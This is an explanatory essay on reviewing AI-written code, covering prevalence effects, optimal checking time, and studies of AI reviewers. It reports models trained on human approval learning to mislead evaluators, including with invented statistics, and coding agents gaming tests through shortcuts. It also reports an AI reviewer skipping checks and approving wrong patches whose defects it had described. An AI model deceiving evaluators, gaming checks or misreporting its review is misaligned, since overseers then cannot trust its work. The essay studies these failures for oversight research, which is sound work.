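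For about half of the participants, 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, the same share as in the unlabelled images. For the others, 50% did. In each group, some people answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

When blasts were rare in the feedback, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer blasts in the same unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers made little difference to individuals but helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. With rare-blast feedback, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, and combined probabilities missed far fewer. Someone who is 40% sure that a cell is cancerous has to answer "no", but their 40% still counts when probabilities are averaged.

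Epping and colleagues then corrected the probabilities by using the images with known answers. If p is the probability someone gave and f is the corrected one, then:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α · ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

The number β moves every answer towards "yes" or "no", and α makes answers more or less extreme. When blasts were rare in the feedback, fitting these numbers separately for each person raised individual misses to nearly 60%, perhaps because each person had seen too few known images for a reliable fit. Averages of nine such answers were also far too low. When the average chance of a blast was roughly 30–40%, about three-quarters of the cells were blasts. Correcting the averages a second time, with all the known images pooled, brought misses down to about 9% and left false alarms at about 3%.

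Adding reviewers does not always help. When Epping and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more because most people were making the same mistake. Two reviewers who both expect an agent's code to be right may similarly be little better than one.

The best of these remedies would be hard to use in code review, because few teams could get nine probability estimates for each change or keep a large stock of changes with known errors. Changing the feedback is more practical, for example by planting errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets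 were common and searchers got feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that adding test targets throughout the task, with feedback after each one, reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the test targets matched the type that people were looking for. A team that plants only simple bugs may therefore help its reviewers find mainly simple bugs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers did not detect more cancers with inserted test cases than when two people read each scan.

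### Supervising a reliable machine

The irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 has two causes. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not automate and have to monitor the rest, which is tiring. They also lose practice at the work they no longer do, so they need more training than before to be ready for the rare moments when they must take over. Similarly, a developer who leaves routine code to an agent loses the familiarity with the project that came from writing it, but still has to solve the problems the agent could not.

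Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike the prevalence effect, both depend on what people believe about the machine. Someone who overestimates an agent may become complacent while its errors are still common. Fleck and Mitroff, by contrast, told people how rare the tools would be and warned them not to answer "no" automatically, but people without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

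Mitchell and colleagues apply both ideas to AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. That assumption about tests would let through every wrong patch that passes them. They also describe approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve after many permission requests. They argue for redesigning agents but give no catch rates, so their paper can't show how much complacency lowers them.

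### How much checking is worth the time

Even a reviewer with perfect concentration should spend less time on work that is rarely wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much less. Suppose a draft contains one important error with probability q. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing the error takes R minutes. Missing it uses up c minutes later, often of someone else's time.

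Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contained an error and the reviewer has missed it is q · e^(−V/κ). The reviewer finds such an error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking should therefore stop when

q · e^(−V/κ) · (c − R) ÷ κ = 1

The best checking time is V = κ · ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R). If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it is worth. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. The table uses these invented values, with catch and escape rates calculated from Lijo's formulas.

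| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

As drafts improve, the escape rate stays the same until the reviewer no longer checks at all, because the reviewer always stops once the chance of a missed error falls to q†. A better draft reaches that point sooner. In Lijo's words, "A better model makes the work faster, not cleaner." The catch rate drops from 97% to 15%, even though the reviewer still spends the time optimally and each error is as easy to find as before. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would probably think reviewers had stopped paying attention.

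The result assumes that the reviewer counts all 600 minutes lost to a missed error. If the reviewer counts only the 60 minutes they will personally lose, q† rises to 10%. Drafts with a 10% error rate would then go unchecked, and all of their errors would be missed.

It also assumes that errors stay equally easy to find. Suppose a newer model makes errors in 2% of drafts instead of 10%, but each takes 10 minutes to find instead of 5. The best amount of time to spend checking falls from about 12 minutes to under 2, and the share of drafts with a missed error doubles to 1.7%. The reviewer is still better off, since the average time lost to checking, repairs and missed errors falls from about 18 minutes a draft to 12. This is probably the strongest argument that subtler errors could make finished work less accurate even with careful reviewers, but the calculation only assumes that errors become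 much harder to find.

### Other ways of finding errors

The escape rate is constant because of the curve Lijo chose, in which each minute of searching is equally likely to find a remaining error. When he tried curves in which searching becomes more or less productive over time, the escape rate was no longer constant.

Whether the escape rate falls as drafts improve depends on whether searching becomes more or less productive with time. The first minutes may be the most productive, as when some errors stand out and others are nearly invisible. With the same costs and one of Lijo's alternative curves that fits this case (a Weibull curve with shape 0.5), the escape rate falls from about 2.4% to 1.1% when the error rate falls from 10% to 2%. Searching may instead become more productive with time, because a reviewer must understand a change before seeing what is wrong with it. With shape 2, the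 escape rate rises from about 0.2% to 0.3% over the same range. The second curve seems closer to reviewing unfamiliar code, but that is a guess.

Letting reviewers stop as soon as they find an error, instead of reading for a fixed time, makes a smaller difference. The escape rate is then 0.60% for drafts with a 30% error rate, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so it rises slightly as drafts improve.

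On every curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate spends no more time checking than one who knows the true rate, and lets through at least as many errors. On the original curve and with the assumptions above, a reviewer who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking a draft but lets through ten times as many errors. After counting the time someone spends dealing with those errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes a draft. These figures apply when the true error rate is above about 8.5%. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure should check more.

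Few reviewers know the true error rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, a team would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly and find no errors. A streak of 50 correct changes, as in the example at the start of this section, is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. On those terms, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

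When its instructions gave an accurate error rate, the reviewer checked more as errors became more common. Under the formula, checking should increase gradually, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of reviews, and at rates of 10% and above it made all nine in every review. A full check caught every planted error, so none escaped at those rates. The experiment therefore could not test the prediction that the escape rate stays constant, because that prediction assumes a search is never complete.

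For another 40 drafts, the true error rate was 30%, but the reviewer's instructions gave it as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. If 12 of the 40 drafts had an error, as a 30% rate implies, it missed about three-quarters of them. It corrected every error its lookups exposed, so the misses came from not looking up the others. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through.

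Wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs even when the instructions also told the reviewer to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, and Lijo notes that it "says nothing directly about people". People rarely receive an error rate as a number, and they may miss an error while looking straight at it. The result is more useful as a warning about automated review. If a pipeline tells its AI reviewer how reliable the drafting model has been, the reviewer could skip most of the checking because of a figure that is out of date or comes from easier tasks.

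### Changes merged without revision

Pull request records show how often people change an agent's work before accepting it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 merged pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Someone modified 214 of them (45%) between submission and merging, and the projects merged the other 261 (55%) exactly as submitted.

A correct change needs no revision, so the 55% doesn't measure careless review. In the invented example in the opening section, the later model's changes were wrong 5% of the time. Perfect reviewers would leave 95% of them unrevised, and reviewers who approved everything without reading would leave 100%. As agents improve, the share of changes merged without revision will rise however carefully people review them.

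The record also leaves out checks made before a pull request is opened, when a developer may have read the code and rejected earlier versions. Data on merged pull requests also exclude the bad changes that reviewers rejected. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 closed agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity), of which the projects had rejected 4,274, or 39%. Not all of those rejections reflect bad code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed clear failures by the agent.

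Review records are also hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* also cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review, but in the set of 11,048, only 1,249 (11%) had no human comment. The two figures cover different projects and count different things, since someone can comment without submitting a formal review. Neither figure measures whether a person read the code, because people can read a change without leaving a trace or approve it without reading it.

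*On the Use of Agentic Coding* found no statistically significant difference in how much agent and human pull requests were revised, measured by commits, lines and files changed. If reviewers were approving agent code with little checking, it should have been revised less than human code, unless it also contained more errors.

The revisions suggest that errors were still common in 2025. Bug fixes were the most common kind, appearing in 102 of the 214 revised pull requests. So more than a fifth of all the merged pull requests had a bug that someone fixed before merging, and the true error rate was higher if other errors went unnoticed. At a rate of 21%, Lijo's example costs would justify about 16 minutes of checking for each change. The records do not show whether anyone spent that long checking the 261 unrevised changes, or whether those changes needed it.

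## Training on human approval and errors people do not notice

How people check work can also affect which errors a model makes, because developers train models on people's judgments.

### How approval becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two steps. First, developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences as a score. Then the language model produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use a reward model because having people judge every output in the second step would cost too much.

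The reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is correct. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 70% of answers with a hidden mistake and 20% of answers with a visible one (these figures are invented). A model gets the most reward for solving a problem, but if it can't, it gets much more for a hidden mistake than for a visible one, so training pushes its wrong answers towards mistakes that people miss. On this reasoning, the effect should be strongest on tasks that the model can't do.

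### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge the work of two small models, one per task, before and after training. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to contest-style problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

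For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.

The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The reward matched human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The programming half of the experiment is therefore about training on weak tests that imitate human approval.

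The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table gives either the percentages before and after training or the change in percentage points.

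| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | +18.3 |

Correctness barely improved. People approved more of the work, but the work was hardly better.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People accepted the trained model's wrong answers to these questions more often than the earlier model's, so the rise can't come merely from training having removed visible mistakes.

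Less careful checking doesn't seem to explain the result either. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's work, although with so few people the average increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### How the programs became harder to judge

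Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that the evaluator wrote. One passed four tests and fully convinced its evaluator, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the problem's full set.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 roubles, and each person has a note worth 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The earlier model's solution included this condition:

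```
if b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25:
```

One program looked at the two previous people in the queue even when there were none, and an evaluator easily saw the error. The trained model's program checked that an earlier person existed before looking back. It was also wrong, but it passed all five tests its evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it.

Wrong programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the trained model was good at passing. In this case less tidy code hid the errors, contrary to the argument that polish misleads reviewers.

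When answering questions, the trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence than the earlier model. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and in one case supported it with made-up economic statistics.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had been almost perfect at this on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but on the model trained for approval, the probe was not much better than guessing.

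### Training on correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer or passing all of a problem's tests. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards.

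This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the model's ability. The model trained on correctness was the one that improved, but it fooled people less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater skill made errors harder to spot.

The evidence is weaker for question answering than for programming. In question answering, the correctness reward ignored the model's argument, so it didn't train the model to argue convincingly, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. They may have accepted fewer wrong answers because the model argued badly, not because its errors were easier to see. The programming comparison is cleaner because the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. But the models were small and improved only a little, so the control can't show what a much larger gain in ability would do.

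### Whether the model had the information it needed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenged the experiment after reading its code and rerunning part of it. They found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated about 86–88% of them insufficient. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only score an argument on whether it sounded right.

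When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, their models learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of the questions. Like the model in the invented example that can't solve the problem, these models had little chance of learning to be right and could raise their score only by being more persuasive.

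Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

They conclude that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original result in this setting, but their own data contradict this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

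Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real judges with little time can't check a long text either, and that an earlier study they were following had also withheld the full story from its judges. They added that many training systems shorten inputs, although the largest companies can probably afford not to. They also said they had never rewarded or asked for deception.

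The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. A hurried rater might well judge an argument without reading the source, but a developer would normally want the model to see the text it is answering questions about. Wen and colleagues also presented their setup as standard practice, and Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentions the missing text. The shortened stories also make it unclear how the model in the control could become more accurate on questions it lacked the information to answer. It may have picked up clues from the wording of the answers.

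The programming task had similar but less severe problems. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task with corrections, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its effect.

They also didn't repeat the human evaluations, so we know that their corrected training produced more right answers, but not whether people found the remaining wrong answers more convincing. Even if people did, they might accept fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose the false acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. People would then accept a wrong answer to about 20% of all questions, compared with 24% before training.

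Wen and colleagues' results are still informative, because their evaluators could read the passages yet accepted more wrong answers. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to be convincing when it can't learn to be correct, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

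*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. These counts don't show how often a careful reader would have caught the misleading language.

### Rewards based on tests

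Much of the training of coding models now rewards passing tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward for code generation on running the code whenever developers can check the result. Such a reward doesn't depend on how confident or tidy the code looks, but it favours errors that the tests don't expose, which people may or may not notice.

| | The tests expose the error | The tests don't expose the error |
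|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers notice it | A crash on ordinary input | A password written in the code |
| Most reviewers miss it | A wrong result on a rare input that the tests include | A missing ownership check |

Training on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice (the top row), so the errors left after approval training alone are mostly ones they miss. Training on tests discourages the errors that tests catch (the left column). If a model is trained only on tests, reviewers can still catch some of the remaining errors, such as the password. Test training should therefore harm human review less than approval training does, unless reviewers mainly rely on tests themselves. Wen and colleagues' evaluators mainly relied on tests, which resembled the ones used in training. Many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also rely on automated tests.

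*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explains that when a wrong solution passes the tests, training reinforces whatever the agent did to produce it. The team reviewed the steps that one of its models took on training tasks and found that 30% of attempts fitted the code too closely to the tests the agent could see. Those attempts succeeded less often than average (52% compared with 60%), so the reward may not have favoured them. But agents may do this more on hard tasks, which would lower the success rate even if the habit raised their chance of reward.

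Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts succeeded. A copied solution may well be correct, so a reviewer might have no error to find. But the agent learns to look for answers, which won't help when nobody has solved the task.

The Qwen team then added a filter for tasks with unsuitable tests and a monitor for shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the earlier model, which was much worse at the actual work.

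### Unnecessary changes that pass the tests

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (*PreciseCoder*, 2026) examined a subtler effect of training on tests. They trained Qwen models to repair programs with one faulty line, using either a reward for passing the tests or one that also gave credit for fixing the fault without changing lines unnecessarily. To decide which changes were necessary, they put parts of the model's edit into the known fix and ran the tests again.

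They also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models. The last two columns cover the correct programs, and "broken" means a program no longer passed its tests.

| Model and reward | Faulty programs repaired | Lines edited | Edited lines that were necessary | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
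| Small, before training | 36.5% | 15.3 | 35.8% | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Small, tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Small, combined reward | 55.3% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Large, before training | 72.9% | 7.4 | 49.8% | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| Large, tests only | 76.3% | 7.9 | 43.2% | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| Large, combined reward | 79.3% | 2.6 | 79.2% | 45.8% | 11.1% |

After training on tests alone, the models altered correct programs more often but broke them less often. One would expect this from a reward that penalises only the harm that tests detect. Unnecessary changes that pass the tests still give reviewers more to read, and they may do damage that the tests miss. Zhan and colleagues didn't check the extra changes for such damage. They also asked the models to fix every program, including the correct ones, so some of the unnecessary edits may come from following that misleading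 instruction.

The claim that training on tests teaches models to edit more is only partly right. The small model's edits grew from about 4 to 8 lines during training, but on new tasks it edited slightly fewer lines than before training, while the large model edited slightly more. The share of edits that were necessary fell more consistently, including in a third model of intermediate size.

The results with the combined reward support the same conclusion as Wen and colleagues' control. The small model repaired as many programs with either reward, but its edits were less than a quarter as long with the combined one. The reward therefore affected how much unnecessary work a reviewer would face, even though the model's repair ability was the same. Stronger models also make unnecessary edits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 86.1% of the faulty programs, but only 61.5% of the lines it edited were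 necessary, and it changed more than half of the correct programs.

### Feedback from users

Human approval is still used to train coding agents. The Qwen team also trains on signals from real users, such as their comments and behaviour, and regards users as the most faithful judges because they know what they wanted. It reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points.

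Users may be better judges than paid raters because they use the result and may discover a mistake days later. This improves training only if the training signal includes those later discoveries. If a user thanks the agent and closes the session before an error appears, that feedback counts as approval of work that contains the error. Higher benchmark scores don't show how often this happens.

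## AI reviewers and plausible-but-wrong patches

Even if training leaves errors that people don't notice, another model might find them. A model that writes better code should also review code better. If models get better at finding errors as fast as their errors get harder to see, people won't need to spot the subtle ones themselves.

That reply depends on which errors an AI reviewer catches and how many. In the invented example in the opening section, the later model makes 50 errors in 1,000 changes, and 23 get past human reviewers. Suppose the team adds an AI reviewer that rejects 55% of the wrong changes before people read them. If it catches obvious and subtle errors equally often, about 10 errors still get through. If it catches all 20 obvious errors but only 7 or 8 of the 30 subtle ones, about 16 get through, because people would have caught most of the obvious ones anyway.

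### Three reviewers and 90 patches

Shen and colleagues assembled their 90 Django patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct, to test AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch once at each of three effort settings (low, medium and high), for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

The reviewer received the issue text and a copy of Django with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. Its instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

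| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
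| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, though Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Opus made almost all of its gain between low and medium effort, at about 41 cents for each extra wrong patch it caught. Going from medium to high caught one more for $2.30, which is still cheap compared with a developer's time.

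Some low-effort reviews involved almost no checking. Whenever a model skipped its written reasoning, it approved the patch. At low effort, Opus approved 12 correct and 6 wrong patches without written reasoning, so its low false-alarm rate comes partly from approving code by default.

Suppose, as the stronger tests suggest for Django, that 17% of the patches a project received were wrong. With Opus at high effort as the only reviewer, fewer than 8 wrong patches in every 100 submitted would get through instead of 17, and about 5 correct ones would be rejected. This would be useful, but no setting in the experiment caught even 60% of the wrong patches. The reviewers were also probably newer than the models that wrote the patches, since Yu and colleagues took the patches from the leaderboard at the end of 2025. If reviewing ability had kept pace with the ability to write plausible code, the newer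 models should have had an advantage in reviewing the older models' patches.

### Defects that reviewers described and then passed

The models sometimes accepted a wrong patch even though their written feedback described the defect that made it wrong. They accepted wrong patches in 290 reviews, and their feedback described the defect in 111 of those and part of the defect in another 64. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches and correctly described the defect in 16 of them.

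Adding these cases to the rejections that named the defect gives a rough measure of how often each model noticed it. The models described the defect in 21 to 25 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and in 33 to 36 at high effort. Opus at high effort described it in 36 but rejected only 22 of those patches. More effort seems to help a model find defects, but the model doesn't always reject a patch after finding its defect.

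A team that uses the reviewer only to accept or reject patches would lose this information, while a developer who read the comments on accepted patches would learn about many of the defects. How much that would help depends on how often the models also raise concerns about correct patches that they accept, which Shen and colleagues did not measure. Their figures also rely on two Claude models to classify the feedback, and no person checked the results.

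Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. A maintainer might want to know about such a defect, even though the benchmark counts the rejection as a mistake.

### Disputed labels and other limits

The reviewers may have been right to accept some of the wrong patches, since 32 of the 55 failed tests for behaviour the issue may not require. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32, but only 1 of the 6 patches that failed tests for behaviour the issue clearly required.

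Excluding the 32 leaves 23 wrong patches. The number accepted fell from 13 at low effort to 8 at high effort for Opus, from 12 to 9 for Sonnet and from 17 to 11 for Haiku. Acceptance also fell in the full sample, but with so few patches none of these differences meets the researchers' threshold. Opus at high effort accepted about 35% of these patches, compared with 45% in the full sample.

Neither figure is clearly the right one, because Claude Opus 5.5 both classified the issues and reviewed the patches. If it overlooked a requirement when reviewing a patch, it may also have overlooked it when classifying the issue.

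Shen and colleagues also corrected 11 of the labels after the reviews had run. With the original labels, Opus accepted 55% of wrong patches at both medium and high effort, and the main conclusions stayed the same. The researchers preregistered only the Opus experiment, publicly filing its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. They chose the hypotheses for Sonnet and Haiku after seeing the results, so those comparisons are exploratory.

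Shen develops Trust My Bot, which uses an AI reviewer to check code before it leaves a developer's machine, and Zhang is a member of the same company. They have an interest in finding that such reviewers work, but they concluded that no setting is a strong gate. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper.

Every patch was for Django, and Opus remembered many of the official fixes. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose official fix it could reproduce in full, compared with 31% for the other issues. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or those issues may have been harder to review. Either way, Opus could do better or worse on private code.

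### Security flaws found in 2024 and 2025

Belozerov and colleagues also asked models to find and repair the flaws in their collection of shared ChatGPT code, and the results suggest that AI reviewers are improving. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 flaws (56%) and repaired 17. In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found between 44 and 46 of 56 flaws (79–82%) and repaired between 42 and 44 (75–79%).

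The two sets of flaws differ, which could make the progress look larger or smaller than it was. However, of the 28 flaws that appear in both rounds, GPT-4o found 16 and the 2025 models found between 21 and 23. The newer models may have seen the researchers' first results, which were already public, and this could explain some or all of the improvement on those 28.

These rates probably overstate what the models would find in ordinary review. Scanners had flagged every flaw before anyone confirmed it, so the collection contains few of the problems that scanners usually overlook, such as missing ownership checks. The prompt also asked specifically for security issues. Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* that somewhat older models did well on small, self-contained bugs but worse on complex security flaws and large production code.

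Belozerov and colleagues' detection rates also leave out false alarms. Of the 114 files that the models examined in 2025, 66 had no confirmed flaw. One of these contained a single harmless line that writes a message to an error log, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four kinds of weakness in that file. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers' account for general readers, compares the models to "a very sensitive alarm". Such a reviewer can catch more flaws and still waste so much of people's time that they stop reading its reports.

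### Failures that models explain only when asked

An AI reviewer may also leave out a type of failure that it can explain when asked. *The Bug That Shipped* (KatanaLarp, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous developer, describes a test of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model wrote code for ten tasks that often cause trouble in production, then reviewed its own code in the same session. Over more than 3,000 trials, the models caught 13% of the failures that depend on how the software is deployed. When the developer asked about the specific danger, the models explained it every time.

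One task was a scheduler that runs jobs at set times. The models added a lock to stop two threads in the same program from interfering. But many services run several copies of a program at once, and the lock has no effect between copies, so each copy would run every job and customers could be charged twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this in their reviews, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. When asked what would happen with two copies running, all five described the double charge.

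In another task, the code loaded an entire database table into memory before writing it to a file. A model's review praised the code for handling one row at a time, which it did not do. When the developer asked about a table of 500 million rows, the model calculated that the program would need about 500 gigabytes of memory and recommended a fix.

The direct questions contain most of the answer, which makes the gap between 13% and 100% less surprising. Someone who asks what happens when two copies run has already thought of the problem. The open-ended review also tested whether a model could judge which problems were relevant, without knowing whether the requested function would serve ten users or ten million. A reviewer that listed every possible deployment problem would score well on this test but be tiresome in practice, and the post gives no false alarm rates. The developer also chose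 the scenarios and published the results without outside review.

Still, more knowledge alone would not remove the limit seen in this test, because the models already had the relevant knowledge and did not use it unless prompted. A team can partly compensate by giving its AI reviewer a standing list of questions about scale, duplicate jobs and failed connections, but the list only helps with dangers that someone on the team has already thought of.

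### Errors that the author and the reviewer both miss

A model that hasn't learned a rule can't apply it when writing code or when reviewing it. It is also likely to misread an ambiguous request the same way both times. Using a different model to review the code should help, but it may have some of the same gaps because developers probably train their models on much of the same public text and code.

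Belozerov and colleagues found that AI reviewers can miss many of the same flaws. GPT-4.1 missed 10 of the 56 flaws, GPT-5 missed 12 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 11, and all three missed the same six. If their misses were independent, we would expect fewer than one flaw to be missed by all three. Two of the six may come from copies of the same code, and some flaws are harder for any reviewer, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models reason alike. Whatever the cause, a team that adds a third AI reviewer gains much less than it would if the reviewers' misses were independent.

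The same is true of Shen and colleagues' reviewers. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They had 21 of these patches in common, compared with about 13 expected if their errors were independent. Both are Anthropic models, and the disputed labels probably account for some of the agreement.

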